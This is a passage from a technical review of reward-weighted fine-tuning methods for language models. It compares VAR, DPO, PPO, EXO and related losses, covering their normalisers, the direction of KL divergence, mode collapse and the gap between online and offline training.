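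Step 4 looks wrong because it counts the reference model's probabilities twice. Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses sampled from the reference model, so likely responses already appear more often, and step 4 multiplies by π_ref as well. Du and colleagues justify the formula by assuming that the responses in a batch are spread uniformly over all possible texts, but eight answers to eight different questions are far from a uniform sample. Even with a uniform sample, the formula would also have to be multiplied by the number of possible texts.

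The consequences are serious if π_ref is the probability of a whole response. Say a response has a log-probability of −60 for its own prompt, while the seven written for other prompts have log-probabilities of about −250. An off-topic response would have to score 190β points higher to contribute as much to the sum. The response's own term therefore makes up almost all of Ẑ, and the weight becomes

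exp(rᵢ/β) / [(1/B) exp(rᵢ/β) π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ)] = B/π_ref(yᵢ|xᵢ)

The reward cancels, leaving a weight of about 10²⁷ that depends only on how unlikely the response was. Elsewhere, Du and colleagues write the weight as proportional to π_ref exp(r/β). With that numerator, every weight equals B, so the method is plain supervised fine-tuning.

No training run could use weights of 10²⁷, so the software presumably does something else, perhaps averaging the log-probability over tokens. If the average token probability is 0.37 for a response to its own prompt and 0.05 for off-topic responses, a response whose reward is far above theirs gets a weight of 22, and one whose reward only equals theirs gets 11. The reward would then have some effect, but mostly by separating relevant answers from irrelevant ones. Du and colleagues don't specify which probability they use, so this criticism applies to the formula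 but may not apply to the trained models.

Their own checks don't establish that the batch estimate of Z(x) is accurate. Average benchmark accuracy was 67.5% with a batch size of 2, 68.3% with 4 and 68.4% with 8. When they estimated Z(x) from responses sampled in advance, accuracy was 68.3%. They take these results as support for the batch estimate, but accuracy would also change little if the weights hardly mattered. They show that the estimate's variance falls as the batch grows, but that doesn't show whether its average is right.

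### What VAR achieved

Du and colleagues published the work in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2026, with headline claims of a 7.16% average improvement over DPO and results comparable to or better than those of GRPO, with convergence over five times as fast. The main experiments used OffsetBias, a set of 8,500 preference examples, for training and 8,200 conversations about helpfulness and harmlessness for testing. Some of the average reward scores are:

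| Model | DPO from base model | VAR from base model | DPO after SFT | VAR after SFT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 45.7 | 57.4 | 63.0 | 65.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 58.4 | 61.5 | 69.0 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 59.5 | 62.1 | 68.0 | 68.3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 51.6 | 60.6 | 59.2 | 64.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 63.2 | 67.2 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 57.0 | 66.9 | 68.0 | 69.2 |

Comparing VAR with DPO from a base model overstates VAR's advantage. VAR's loss trains the model to write the responses in the dataset, as supervised fine-tuning (SFT) does, whereas DPO only trains it to prefer some responses to others. When both start from an SFT model, VAR's average lead over DPO across the four Llama models falls from 6.6 points to 1.9.

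VAR's lead over DPO stays large on Qwen models, but some DPO runs look poor. Supervised fine-tuning before DPO lowered the 3B model's score by five points. On a 32B model trained at 4-bit precision, DPO after SFT scored 30.6, below the base model's 37.3, and VAR scored 52.5. Better-tuned DPO runs might have closed part of the gap.

The reward model that supplied VAR's weights also produced these scores, and it seems to favour long answers. When asked how to find out the size of a car's fuel tank, the 8B model trained with VAR gave a short, sensible answer that scored 31.7, while the DPO version digressed into liquefied gas regulations and scored 60.8. After SFT, DPO's answers were about twice as long as VAR's, which makes VAR's higher averages more impressive. But a reward model that scores a rambling answer so highly is a poor measure of either method.

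As a separate check, GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with the preferred answers in the test data. When training started from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama, the 1B model won 62% of comparisons after VAR and 29% after DPO. The 3B model won 74% after VAR and 66% after DPO, and the 8B model won 71% and 49%.

In a second experiment, Du and colleagues tested knowledge and problem-solving. They took 10,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, which has four scored responses to each prompt. They trained models with VAR and A-LoL on the best response to each prompt, and with DPO on the best and worst. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B.

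| Benchmark | Base model | DPO | A-LoL | VAR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 67.1 | 68.6 | 68.6 | 69.1 |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 86.1 | 74.5 | 65.0 | 74.3 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 64.6 | 33.5 | 54.9 | 68.9 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 29.3 | 53.1 | 61.1 | 61.4 |
| Average | 61.8 | 57.4 | 62.4 | 68.4 |

All three methods made the model worse at school maths and much better at BIG-Bench Hard. Without BIG-Bench Hard, VAR's average is 70.8, lower than the base model's 72.6. A 32-point gain on that benchmark from training on general chat data more likely reflects learning to answer in the expected format than better reasoning. VAR's advantage over A-LoL comes almost entirely from maths, where its accuracy fell less, and programming, where its accuracy rose slightly while A-LoL's fell. On Llama 2 7B the averages were closer: 20.9 for DPO, 22.7 for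 A-LoL and 24.2 for VAR.

Choosing the best of four responses had already filtered the data before VAR assigned any weights. Neither the benchmark results nor the reward scores include a control with plain fine-tuning on the same 10,000 responses, so the experiments can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of imitating good answers. That distinction matters because the estimate of Z(x) is doubtful.

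VAR takes little compute to train. On a 3B model with four A100 GPUs, one pass through the data took about 37 minutes, compared with 32 for DPO and 28 for plain fine-tuning. These times leave out the reward scores, which Du and colleagues computed beforehand and stored.

### Two anchors at once

Each round of reward weighting applies the exponential again, so repeated rounds move a model past π*. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (He et al., 2026) derives a weighted supervised loss from an objective meant to prevent the model from exploiting errors in the reward and to keep each update stable.

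The simplest objective of this kind has one KL penalty towards the reference model, with temperature β₁, and another towards the current policy π_k, with temperature β₂. By the same argument as for π*, the best next policy is

π_{k+1} ∝ π_ref^a π_k^(1−a) exp(r/(β₁ + β₂)), with a = β₁/(β₁ + β₂)

If every fit is exact, the policy converges over repeated rounds to π_ref exp(r/β₁)/Z, the reward-tilted policy for the first penalty alone. The second penalty affects only how fast it converges.

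The weights also become less extreme. For a response sampled from π_k, the weight is proportional to (π_ref/π_k)^a exp(r/(β₁ + β₂)). With β₁ = 0.1 and β₂ = 0.9, the reward appears as exp(r) instead of exp(10r), and the log-ratio shrinks to a tenth. If the log-ratio has a standard deviation of 2, a response with a log-ratio one standard deviation above average gets 1.5 times the weight of one with a log-ratio one standard deviation below. With the full ratio, it would get 55 times the weight. Progress is slow, however, because each round closes only a tenth of the remaining gap in log-probability.

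He and colleagues report better results than RLHF and online preference learning on a range of benchmarks. If these results hold up, they would suggest that the NVIDIA result was due more to a poor choice of data and temperature than to a limit of weighted losses.

### Reweighting ordinary fine-tuning

Many datasets have no reward scores, only demonstrations that somebody considered good enough to keep. Fine-tuning on them amounts to reward weighting with a reward of 1 for the kept examples and 0 for everything else. It maximises the lower bound on expected reward that Mukherjee and colleagues used, which becomes loose as the model moves away from the data source μ.

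Importance-weighted SFT, which Qin and Springenberg proposed in 2025, tightens the bound. Let q be a frozen copy of the model from some point during training. Applying the inequality u ≥ 1 + log u to π_θ/q instead of π_θ/μ gives

J(π_θ) ≥ E_μ[r(y) (q(y)/μ(y)) (1 + log(π_θ(y)/q(y)))]

This bound equals the true expected reward when π_θ = q. The loss is still a weighted log-probability, but each weight now includes the ratio q/μ.

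In the three-response example, one exact fit with linear weights left the original bound at 1.23, below the true expected reward of 1.57. Setting q to this fitted policy makes the bound equal to the policy's expected reward, and maximising the new bound gives probabilities of 0.27 and 0.73 and an expected reward of 1.73. A second round of reward-weighted regression would give the same policy but would use fresh samples, while this method reuses the old log. Its drawback is that q/μ, like π_ref/μ, can vary enormously for long responses.

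If people wrote the demonstrations, μ's probabilities are unknown. One crude solution is to leave μ out and weight each token by the current model's probability for it, as Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) does. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2026) analyses DFT as a form of reward-weighted regression and describes it as better than plain fine-tuning in some areas of reasoning but unstable on other tasks.

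In ordinary fine-tuning, the push on a token's score is 1 − p, where p is the model's probability for the token. DFT multiplies this by p. A token with a probability of 1% therefore gets a push of 0.99 from ordinary fine-tuning but only about 0.01 from DFT, which pushes hardest on tokens with a probability near 50%. This may be useful when the model already knows roughly how to solve a problem and the demonstration differs only in wording, but it is less useful when the unlikely token is the new fact that the model should learn.

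DFT also changes the target distribution. Suppose the demonstrations continue a sentence with word A 60% of the time and word B 40% of the time. Ordinary fine-tuning leads to the same 60/40 split. DFT weights each log-probability by the current probability, which gives the same gradient as maximising the average probability of the demonstrated word, 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), where p is the model's probability of A. This average is highest at p = 1, so the model would eventually always choose A.

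Anchored SFT adds a KL penalty to limit this drift. If the penalty is a reverse KL and the reference model gives each of the two words a probability of 50%, the optimum is another exponential tilt, with the frequencies 0.6 and 0.4 in place of rewards. The probability of A is then 88% at β = 0.1 and 60% at β = 0.5. So a method designed for data without rewards requires a reference model for the same reason as reward maximisation.

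### The comparisons side by side

| Method and study | Weight | Data | Model size | Compared with | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward-weighted regression, Hu and colleagues | exp(r/5) | 100,000 scored examples | 8B | SFT; PPO | 5.62 against 6.45 and 7.02 (GPT-4 score) |
| Filtering, Hu and colleagues | 0 or 1 | Same, above-average half | 8B | SFT; PPO | 6.05 against 6.45 and 7.02 |
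| A-LoL, tested by Du and colleagues | Advantage × clipped ratio | Best responses to 10,000 prompts | 7B (Qwen2.5) | DPO | 62.4% against 57.4% (four benchmarks) |
| VAR, Du and colleagues | exp(r/β)/Ẑ | Same | 7B (Qwen2.5) | DPO; A-LoL | 68.4% against 57.4% and 62.4% |
| VAR after SFT, Du and colleagues | exp(r/β)/Ẑ | 8,500 preference examples | 0.5B to 32B | DPO after SFT | Higher reward on 9 of 10 models |

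In the NVIDIA study, reward-weighted regression and conditional training are the most closely matched methods, because they used the same examples and almost the same number of GPU hours. PPO used the same prompts but generated new responses and took far more computing time, and the SFT baseline was trained on different data. VAR and A-LoL used the same responses and reward model as each other. DPO used the same prompts as VAR and A-LoL but also trained on the worst responses, and it needed about as much compute per pass as VAR. None of these experiments compares weighted with unweighted training on identical responses.

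## Does reward-weighted training reach the same policy as PPO or DPO?

Reward-weighted regression, PPO with a KL penalty and DPO all have the same optimum in theory, the reward-tilted policy π*. But they measure the distance to it differently, so they can reach different policies if the model can't represent π*, the data doesn't cover it or training stops early.

Online training with a KL penalty minimises the reverse KL, KL(π_θ ‖ π*), because its objective equals a constant minus β times that divergence. Weighted regression minimises the forward KL, KL(π* ‖ π_θ), if its responses come from the reference model. Both divergences are zero only when π_θ = π*. Weighted regression therefore reaches the same policy as ideal online training if the network can represent π* and the logged responses include every response that has appreciable probability under π*.

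### A two-peaked target and a one-peaked model

Suppose good answers to a question are either brief or thorough. Under π*, 70% of answers have about 140 words and 30% have about 200, and lengths within each group are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 10 words. A suitable reward can produce any such target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) does this for a similar two-peaked target p by rewarding outputs that the reference model produces too rarely. In our notation, the reward is β log(p/π_ref), which makes π* equal to p.

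Now suppose the model can only produce a single normal distribution of lengths. The best fits are:

| Fit | Mean length | Standard deviation | Forward KL | Reverse KL | Answers of 160 to 180 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest forward KL | 158 | 29 | 0.47 | 0.94 | 25% |
| Lowest reverse KL | 140 | 10 | 4.8 | 0.36 | 2% |

The forward-KL fit covers both peaks, but a quarter of its answers fall in the gap between them, compared with only 2% of the target's. The reverse-KL fit matches the larger peak and leaves out the thorough answers. Researchers call the first behaviour mass-covering and the second mode-seeking. The reverse KL also has a second, worse minimum at the smaller peak, and gradient descent could get stuck there if it started nearby.

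In text, the outputs between two peaks of the target distribution can be nonsense. If the target is "New York" 60% of the time and "Los Angeles" 40%, a model that chose the two words independently would minimise the forward KL by matching the frequency of each word. It would write "New Angeles" or "Los York" 48% of the time. If it minimised the reverse KL instead, it would always write "New York".

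Real language models choose each word in light of the previous ones, so they don't have this limitation. Ji, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Efficient Exact Optimization of Language Model Alignment*, argue that they are still too restricted to represent π* in general, because multiplying a model's probabilities by an exponentiated reward can produce distributions that no model writing one token at a time can match perfectly. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, instead class large language models as flexible distributions. In their simulations, a normal distribution showed the usual contrast between the two divergences, but a flexible distribution, with a freely adjustable probability for each outcome, fitted both peaks under either divergence. Both points can be right, since a large model may come close to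 π* on most prompts without matching it exactly on all of them.

### Are PPO and weighted fine-tuning the same projection?

Fan claims that PPO-style training and reward-weighted fine-tuning are "instances of the same forward-KL projection", but the proof covers only the weighted loss. PPO approximately maximises the penalised objective, which is equivalent to minimising the reverse KL. *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) correctly states that supervised fine-tuning minimises the forward KL and KL-regularised reinforcement learning minimises the reverse KL.

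Fan also observes, correctly, that both methods update the model with a weighted sum of the gradients of log π_θ. However, the weights differ. The table shows the first push each method gives to the scores (logits) of the earlier three responses when training starts from the reference model. The responses have reference probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2.

| Method | A | B | C |
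| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| KL-penalised reinforcement learning, any β | −0.35 | +0.09 | +0.26 |
| Weighted regression, β = 1 | −0.32 | −0.01 | +0.33 |
| Weighted regression, β = 0.1 | −0.50 | −0.30 | +0.80 |

Reinforcement learning initially raises the score of B, whose reward is above average, while weighted regression lowers it because B is less likely under π* than under the reference. When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β and both methods change the scores in almost the same direction, so the claim is approximately right for a first step. It becomes less accurate as β falls or the model moves away from the reference. Both methods still reach π* if all three scores can be adjusted freely.

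Fan tested the framework on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The first test measured the cosine between the updates from different methods, where 1 means two updates point the same way and 0 means they are perpendicular. The stable setting anchored sampling to the reference model, while the stress setting removed the anchor.

| Setting | PPO-style and GRPO | GRPO and weighted fine-tuning |
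| --- | --- | --- |
| Stable (three seeds) | 1.000, 1.000, 1.000 | 0.203, 0.106, 0.203 |
| Stress (three seeds) | 0.107, 0.219, 0.358 | 0.441, −0.477, −0.430 |

The perfect agreement between PPO and GRPO is weak evidence for the theory. Both multiply the gradients of sampled responses by centred rewards, and PPO's clipping has no effect until the policy has moved, so their first updates should agree whichever KL divergence they minimise. The comparison between GRPO and weighted fine-tuning is more relevant. Their updates are 78 to 84 degrees apart even in the stable setting.

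Fan attributes this difference to weighted fine-tuning operating on tokens and GRPO on whole responses. But GRPO gives every token in a response the same advantage, just as the weighted loss gives every token the same weight. The KL direction can't explain much of the difference either, since the corresponding updates in the three-response example have a cosine of 0.96 at β = 1 and 0.81 at β = 0.1. The difference more likely arises because weighted fine-tuning raises the probability of every sampled response, good or bad. This shared part of the update averages to zero only over many samples drawn exactly from the model, and the experiment sampled at a temperature of 0.7, which favours likely tokens. The measurements also cover only the last two layers.

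In a second experiment, with "thinking" mode on and a limit of 1,024 tokens, only 0.6% of answers could be parsed, and 99.2% of prompts gave no learning signal because all their responses had the same reward. Turning thinking off and raising the limit to 2,048 tokens increased the share of parsable answers to 84.6% and cut the share of prompts without a signal to 60.2%. Any method needs some successes to learn from, so this improvement is not evidence about which divergence PPO minimises.

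The last experiment compared accuracy on 256 maths problems. All the trained models started from the same warm-up, which used a 14B teacher.

| Model | Correct out of 256 |
| --- | --- |
| Base model | 83 |
| Warm-up only | 91 |
| GRPO | 97 |
| Fine-tuning on answers | 100 |
| Reward-weighted context distillation | 106 |

These results don't show whether the weighted method is more accurate than the best standard one, because they come from one seed and the 95% interval for the gap runs from −5.5 to +6.25 percentage points. The weighted method, which scored highest, also learns from a teacher's responses in context, so it isn't the plain weighted loss. Similar accuracy also doesn't imply the same policy, since two models can both solve 40% of problems when one always gives the same answer to each problem and the other varies its attempts. A direct test would have to compare the models' probabilities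 for the same responses after each method had converged.

### How DPO removes the normaliser

DPO starts from the same formula, but uses it to express the reward in terms of the policy. Taking the logarithm of π* = π_ref exp(r/β)/Z and solving for r gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

Both responses in a Bradley–Terry comparison answer the same prompt, so β log Z(x) appears in both rewards and cancels from their difference:

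P(y_w beats y_l) = σ(β log[π*(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π*(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

DPO replaces π* with π_θ and maximises the probability of the recorded preferences. For a preferred response y_w and a rejected response y_l, the loss is

−log σ(β log[π_θ(y_w|x)/π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π_θ(y_l|x)/π_ref(y_l|x)])

In the three-response example at β = 1, the log-ratio under π* is log(0.529/0.2) = 0.97 for C and log(0.292/0.3) = −0.03 for B. The difference of 1 equals the difference between their rewards, so π* predicts that judges will prefer C to B 73% of the time.

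If judges follow the Bradley–Terry model and compare each pair many times, the loss is lowest when the trained model also predicts 73%. But most datasets have only one judgement per pair. The loss on such a pair keeps falling as the predicted preference approaches 100%, so training for long enough can move the policy well past π*.

DPO also determines only the relative probabilities of responses that appear in its pairs. Suppose the data compares A with B but never includes C. At the optimum, B is 1.63 times as likely as A, but C's probability is unrestricted. Probabilities of 0.18, 0.29 and 0.53 for A, B and C fit the data perfectly, but so do 0.38, 0.62 and 0, or 0.04, 0.06 and 0.90. Weighted regression on a log containing only A and B would instead push C's probability towards zero. This is harmful here because C is the best response, but it would be useful if C were gibberish.

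### Which divergence does DPO follow?

Ji and colleagues argue that DPO is closer to weighted regression than to PPO. They generalise it from pairs to K responses sampled from the SFT model, and define two distributions over those K responses:

- a reward distribution, proportional to exp(r/β)
- a model distribution, proportional to π_θ/π_ref

Their generalised DPO loss is the cross-entropy from the reward distribution to the model distribution. They prove that as K approaches infinity, its gradient converges to that of the forward KL from π* to π_θ. Their own method, efficient exact optimisation (EXO), puts the model distribution first in the divergence. In the same limit, its gradient converges to that of the reverse KL, so EXO moves the model in the same direction as ideal reinforcement learning while using samples from the SFT model.

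The theorem does not cover ordinary DPO, which uses two responses and one hard label. With two responses, the model can match any label probabilities exactly under either divergence, so it is more accurate to say that DPO becomes a forward-KL method as the number of scored responses grows.

Ji and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B to summarise Reddit posts, and report these win rates in per cent:

| Method | Against SFT, reward model | Against SFT, GPT-4 | Against the preferred summaries in the data, GPT-4 |
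| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DPO, preference pairs | 68.3 | 57.0 | 30.5 |
| EXO, preference pairs | 92.5 | 83.0 | 55.0 |
| PPO | 93.2 | 77.0 | 52.0 |
| DPO, reward scores | 82.7 | 70.0 | 41.0 |
| EXO, reward scores | 97.3 | 88.5 | 64.0 |
| Best of 128 | 99.3 | 83.5 | 60.0 |

The comparison using reward scores isolates the effect of KL direction better because both methods have soft targets. With preference pairs, EXO also softens the labels, giving the rejected response a small target probability instead of zero. This gives EXO a finite optimum that DPO lacks, which could explain part of its lead. With reward scores, the reverse-KL version still wins by a wide margin.

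The result was similar in a controlled experiment where GPT-2 Large completed movie reviews and the true reward was a sentiment classifier's score. At the same KL divergence from the SFT model, EXO consistently earned more reward. The generalised DPO loss did better with four responses per prompt than ordinary DPO with pairs, but worse with eight than with four. More samples should bring the loss closer to the forward KL, so this decline fits the argument that the forward KL is the problem. However, the measure favours EXO, because getting the most reward for a given KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref) is the same goal as minimising the reverse KL to π*. It also doesn't account for how much variety a method preserves.

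### Fitting the formula by least squares

The formula for π* also leads to a regression problem. For every response,

β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] = r(x, y) − V(x), where V(x) = β log Z(x)

so a model can learn to match the two sides by minimising the average of

(r(x, y) − V(x) − β log[π_θ(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)])²

If the samples cover every response and V(x) is correct, only π* makes this loss zero. In the three-response example at β = 1, V is 1.03 and the targets for the log-ratios of A, B and C are −1.03, −0.03 and 0.97. Training on a sample of A therefore directly lowers A's probability until its log-ratio reaches the target. Weighted regression never does this, because its weights are all positive. Like DPO and PPO, squared-error methods can learn from bad responses in this way. They also use the size of the reward, which an ordinary preference label doesn't record.

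The difficulty is that V(x) contains the normaliser. Six methods deal with it in different ways:

- DRO (direct reward optimisation), from Richemond and colleagues (2024), trains a second network to predict V(x), so it works with one scored response per prompt.
- REBEL, from Gao and colleagues (2024), subtracts the equation for one response from the equation for another, so V(x) cancels as in DPO. It repeats the procedure with the latest policy as the reference.
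- OREO, the reasoning method of Wang, Hao and colleagues, applies the equation to each token and learns a value for every partial response.
- Kimi k1.5, a reasoning model that the Kimi Team described in 2025, used the average reward of several responses to the same prompt in place of V(x).
- A*-PO, from Brantley and colleagues (2025), estimates V(x) before training from samples of the reference model, then needs only one new response per prompt at each step.
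- QRPO (quantile reward policy optimisation), from Matrenok and colleagues (2025), replaces each reward with its rank among the reference model's responses, on a scale from 0 to 1.

QRPO's ranks are uniformly distributed under the reference model if no two rewards are equal, so Z is exactly β(exp(1/β) − 1) for every prompt. At β = 0.1, this gives V = 0.77. But like best-of-N, QRPO ignores how much better one response is than another, because it uses only their ranks.

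An error in V(x) matters much less online, where the samples come from the current model. The average gradient of the squared error is then proportional to the gradient of KL(π_θ ‖ π*), whatever value V(x) takes, so V(x) acts only as a baseline that reduces noise. Kimi's average can therefore work even though it underestimates V(x). In the three-response example, V(x) is 1.03 and the average reward under the reference is 0.70. With samples from the reference model, using 0.70 for V(x) would give target probabilities that add up to 1.39, so the model could not match all three.

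A*-PO benefits from the same property. If the reference model solves a problem 1% of the time and β = 0.1, the true V is 0.54, but the estimate from eight failed attempts would be zero. Brantley and colleagues still report results competitive with PPO, GRPO and REBEL on mathematical reasoning, with training up to twice as fast and over 30% less peak memory.

So the squared-error methods follow the reverse KL when they train on fresh samples. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) concludes that FlowRL also minimises the reverse KL and remains prone to mode-seeking, even though it learns the normaliser to construct an exponential target. With logged samples, the squared error measures how much log(π_θ/π*) varies across the logged responses once V(x) has been fitted. It is then neither the forward nor the reverse KL, and responses missing from the log don't affect it. If the log contained only A and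 B, knowing the correct V(x) in advance would determine both of their probabilities and leave the remaining 53% for C. If V(x) were fitted instead, many other solutions would be possible, as with DPO.

### Why do KL-penalised models lose variety?

On checkable problems, the loss of variety shows up as a lower pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts is correct. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) say that pass@k often falls even as pass@1 rises. Variety also matters outside maths. Korbak and colleagues note that a model with a full distribution over answers can express uncertainty, and that large models' uncertainty estimates are well calibrated.

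There are two main explanations for the loss of variety. GX-Chen and colleagues attribute it to the target policy, π*. At β = 0.001, which they describe as commonly used, a reward difference of 0.1 makes one response about 10⁴³ times as likely as another with the same reference probability, so even perfect training would produce a model with almost no variety. π* also keeps the reference model's odds between equally rewarded answers, so a rare correct answer stays rare relative to common correct answers at every β.

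Their simulation shows how β balances reward against probability under the reference policy. One good response has a reward of 0.75 and a reference log-probability of −4.05, and another has a reward of 1 and a reference log-probability of −5.95. According to the formula, they are equally likely under π* when β = (1 − 0.75)/(5.95 − 4.05) ≈ 0.13. As predicted, the trained policies' preferred response changed between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

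Their remedy, mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold. From these it picks an anchor z, usually the one most likely under the reference, and gives every other good response y the reward

r(z) + β(log π_ref(z) − log π_ref(y))

If two correct answers have reference probabilities of 0.4 and 0.01, the rarer one gets a bonus of β log 40, or about 3.7β, which makes the two equally likely under the new target. GX-Chen and colleagues report better quality and diversity for language models and models that generate molecules. However, giving equal probability to all responses that pass the threshold could bring back the plain entropy bonus's bias towards long answers and ideas that can be phrased in many ways.

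Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the divergence instead. They use α-DPG to train towards the filtered model, which is the reference model conditioned on success. Setting α = 0 gives the forward KL, and values near 1 approach the reverse KL (this α is unrelated to the entropy temperature). With the forward KL, each sampled response is weighted by p(y)/π_θ(y), where p is the filtered model, so correct answers count for more when the current model rarely gives them.

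They trained a 7B model on 10,000 theorems in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. Every method trained for 200 steps with 512 proof attempts per step. They then sampled 256 proofs for each of 200 held-out theorems. They called a theorem easy if at least 80% of its proofs were correct, and medium if 20% to 80% were.

| Method | Medium theorems that became easy | Theorems no longer solved | Theorems newly solved | Theorems solved at least once |
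| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| α-DPG, α = 0.25 | 26 | 3 | 7 | 177 |
| α-DPG, α = 0.999 | 53 | 16 | 6 | 163 |
| GRPO, no KL penalty | 62 | 24 | 3 | 151 |
| GRPO, β = 0.1 | 34 | 3 | 4 | 173 |

The starting model solved about 173 theorems. GRPO without a penalty made the model more reliable on theorems it could already prove fairly often, but the model stopped proving many of the harder ones. For one theorem that Kruszewski and colleagues examined closely, all 16 proofs sampled from the GRPO model were identical. Training closer to the forward KL improved reliability less but gave the best coverage.

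However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence. With α close to 1, the correction p/π_θ almost disappears from the weights, and α-DPG becomes ordinary reward maximisation, which has no preference for one mix of correct answers over another. GRPO with β = 0.1 lost only three theorems, even though a KL-penalised objective minimises the reverse KL, so a stronger penalty can preserve coverage without switching to the forward KL. Kruszewski and colleagues leave open whether the divergences have different optima for this model or just lead to different paths during a short run. They suggest testing this by raising α gradually. If the path matters, models that start near the forward KL should keep more variety.

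These explanations are compatible, because when β is small the objective barely penalises a limited or briefly trained model for dropping some of the correct answers in its target. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025) supports this account. In its analysis, diversity falls continuously without a KL penalty. If the starting model is reasonably capable, adding the penalty preserves some diversity but lowers training accuracy.

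*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the pressure towards mode collapse to maximising average reward, and a KL penalty can only counteract that pressure, not remove it. The paper proposes dividing each outcome's reward by the policy's current probability of producing it. If each update treats that probability as fixed, the average update is Σ r(y) ∇ log π_θ(y). Reward-weighted regression with linear weights on uniformly distributed data has the same update, so the proposal is in effect a forward-KL method that trains on samples from the current policy.

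Changing the direction of the KL penalty is different from changing the direction of the fit to π*. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that training with a penalty of β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ) doesn't follow the gradient of a forward KL to any fixed target. Experiments with such penalties are therefore weak evidence about weighted regression. When He and colleagues penalised departures from both the reference and the current policy, using forward KL for the current-policy penalty made learning steadier but gave lower final performance. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) also found that a reverse-KL penalty worked better for maths on a 1.7B model, probably because the forward version kept entropy too high.

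### Why does online training often win?

The direction of the divergence and the source of the samples are separate choices:

| Divergence to the target | Fixed samples | Fresh samples |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forward KL | Weighted regression, filtering | α-DPG at α = 0 |
| Reverse KL | EXO | PPO with a KL penalty |

PPO and offline weighted regression differ both in their loss and in whether they train on fresh samples, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of either. To study the effect of fresh samples, researchers have mostly compared online and offline versions of preference methods.

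In *Understanding the Performance Gap between Online and Offline Alignment Algorithms*, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that online methods did better than offline ones at the same KL divergence from the starting model. Neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the gap alone, and it persisted across different kinds of loss and with larger models. Policies trained offline were better at telling which of two responses people preferred, but worse at writing good responses. A loss such as DPO's can therefore improve without the model's responses improving as much.

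The gap is surprising because a reward model trained on a set of preferences contains no information that the preferences lacked, and using it to score newly sampled text adds no human judgements. Swamy and colleagues (2025) prove in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* that online and offline training have the same optimum if the policy and the reward model can represent equivalent sets of preferences. But when they used DPO to train models to summarise Reddit posts, the online version did better than the offline version, even though both used the same loss and the same original human preferences.

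Their explanation is that judging a good answer is often simpler than writing one. A reward model can learn a simple rule from limited data, and online training then searches only for policies that do well under that rule. Offline training has to find a good policy directly, from a much larger set of possibilities. If this is right, online training's advantage should disappear when judging is as hard as writing. It did disappear in two tests. In one, summaries had only two words. In the other, the reward measured overlap with a particular human-written summary, which the reward model would have to know to judge well.

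This explanation applies most clearly to methods that learn from preferences without a reward model. Reward-weighted regression already uses one, so it can benefit from a simple scoring rule even offline. The results for EXO, which was trained on scored samples from the SFT model, are consistent with this. GPT-4 preferred EXO's summaries to the SFT model's 88.5% of the time, compared with 77.0% for PPO's summaries. Fresh samples were therefore not essential for that task, although a single comparison with PPO could also reflect how well each method was tuned.

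Fresh samples also help with coverage, even when nobody scores them. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) analyses ComPO. The online version of this method keeps a fixed set of preference pairs but samples new text from the current policy to estimate its reverse KL from the reference. If the method keeps this divergence below a limit, its performance guarantee can depend on how well the reference covers nearby policies rather than every possible policy. The limit doesn't itself ensure good coverage, because a policy with a small average divergence can still make a few responses far more likely than the reference does.

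In the earlier example with no data on C, the policy that gives C a probability of 0.90 fits the preferences between A and B perfectly, but its divergence from the reference is 1.16, so a limit of 0.5 would rule it out. The same limit would allow the policies that give C probabilities of 0 and 0.53, which have divergences of 0.35 and 0.32. Unscored samples can show that the model has moved too far from the reference, but choosing between those two policies requires a person or a reliable reward model to score C.

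## When do exponential weights fail?

Reward-weighted regression can fail because the weighted sample gives a poor estimate of the target π*, or because π* is itself a bad policy. A small β increases both risks. More samples improve the estimate, but if π* is bad, they can make the resulting policy worse.

### How much of the sample still counts?

If a few responses have very large weights, the others hardly affect training. The effective sample size measures how far this has gone. For N responses with weights w₁, …, w_N, it is

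N_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

N_eff is the number of equally weighted responses that would give about the same precision as the N weighted ones. Fan takes the formula from Leslie Kish, a survey statistician. N_eff equals N when all the weights are equal and 1 when a single response has all the weight. For four responses that score 0, 0, 1 and 2, N_eff is 2.3 at β = 1 but only 1.04 at β = 0.25.

Suppose the rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with mean m and standard deviation σ. The average of exp(r/β) is then exp(m/β + σ²/(2β²)), and the average of its square is exp(2m/β + 2σ²/β²). With many samples, the usable fraction is

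N_eff/N = (E[exp(r/β)])² / E[exp(2r/β)] = exp(−σ²/β²)

The average reward under π* is σ²/β higher than under the reference, so a larger improvement leaves a smaller usable fraction.

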